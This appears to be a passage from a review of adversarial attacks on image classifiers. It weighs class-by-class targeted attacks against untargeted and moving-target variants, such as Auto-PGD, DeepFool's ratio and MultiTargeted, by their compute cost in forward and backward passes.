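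The implementation mattered much more than the choice of target. The untargeted ImageNet scores come from a version of Auto-PGD that uses the DLR loss. The original version, which used cross-entropy, scored only 39.1% under L∞ and 36.2% under L2, though the two versions may differ in more than the loss. Testing only the original would have led to a large overestimate of the benefit of attacking class by class.

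These results seem less favourable to class-by-class attacks than Gowal and colleagues' equal-budget comparison, where MultiTargeted beat PGD by about half a point on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Differences between the tests could explain this. AttackBench includes undefended models and scores attacks over a range of perturbation sizes. It also runs Auto-PGD in a ten-round search for the smallest successful ε, which leaves about 200 passes per round. That allows 100 steps for an untargeted attack but only about 11 per class for an attack on nine classes, compared with 100 per class in AutoAttack.

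AttackBench doesn't test any attack on a single hidden unit, and neither do newer benchmarks. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) compares black-box attacks that transfer from several surrogate models. Scionis and colleagues' algorithm is more relevant here. It chose attacks by their gain per pass and made little use of targeted runs under L∞.

### One run with a moving target

An attack may not need a separate run for each class if it can change its target along the way. Jaroudi, Malý and colleagues (2022), in *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis*, tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits. At each step, their attack picks the rival class t with the smallest value of

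(z_y − κz_t) / ‖κ∇z_t − ∇z_y‖₂

and takes a short step towards it. The constant κ, which is at most 1, provides a safety margin by making the rival's logit exceed the true class's by a little more than the linear estimate requires. With κ = 1, this is DeepFool's ratio, but DeepFool takes the full step that the ratio suggests, while this attack always moves by 0.06.

In runs of 15 steps, the moving-target attack succeeded about as often as nine separate attacks on fixed targets and was roughly nine times faster. This suggests that an attacker doesn't have to commit to each class in turn.

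But the ninefold saving depends on how Jaroudi and colleagues computed the gradients. Both versions of their attack compute the gradients of all the logits at every step, although a fixed-target attack needs only the gradient of one logit difference, which takes one forward and one backward pass. With ordinary backward passes and ten classes, nine fixed targets would take 18 passes per step. The moving target would take 11, one forward and ten backward, so it would be only about 1.6 times as fast. On ImageNet, a moving target that considered all 1,000 classes would take 1,001 passes per step and be far slower than nine fixed targets.

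The networks were also small and fully connected, and their input images were only 14 × 14 pixels. PGD with steps ten times as long beat the moving target on most of the networks trained with Jaroudi and colleagues' own method.

On larger models, however, some evidence favors fixed targets. Untargeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss also has a moving target, the strongest rival class, and needs only two passes per step. In Croce and Hein's comparison, it was nearly always weaker than attacking nine fixed targets, though it also had fewer steps. Nobody seems to have compared fixed targets on these models with a moving target chosen by DeepFool's ratio, using the same number of passes for both.
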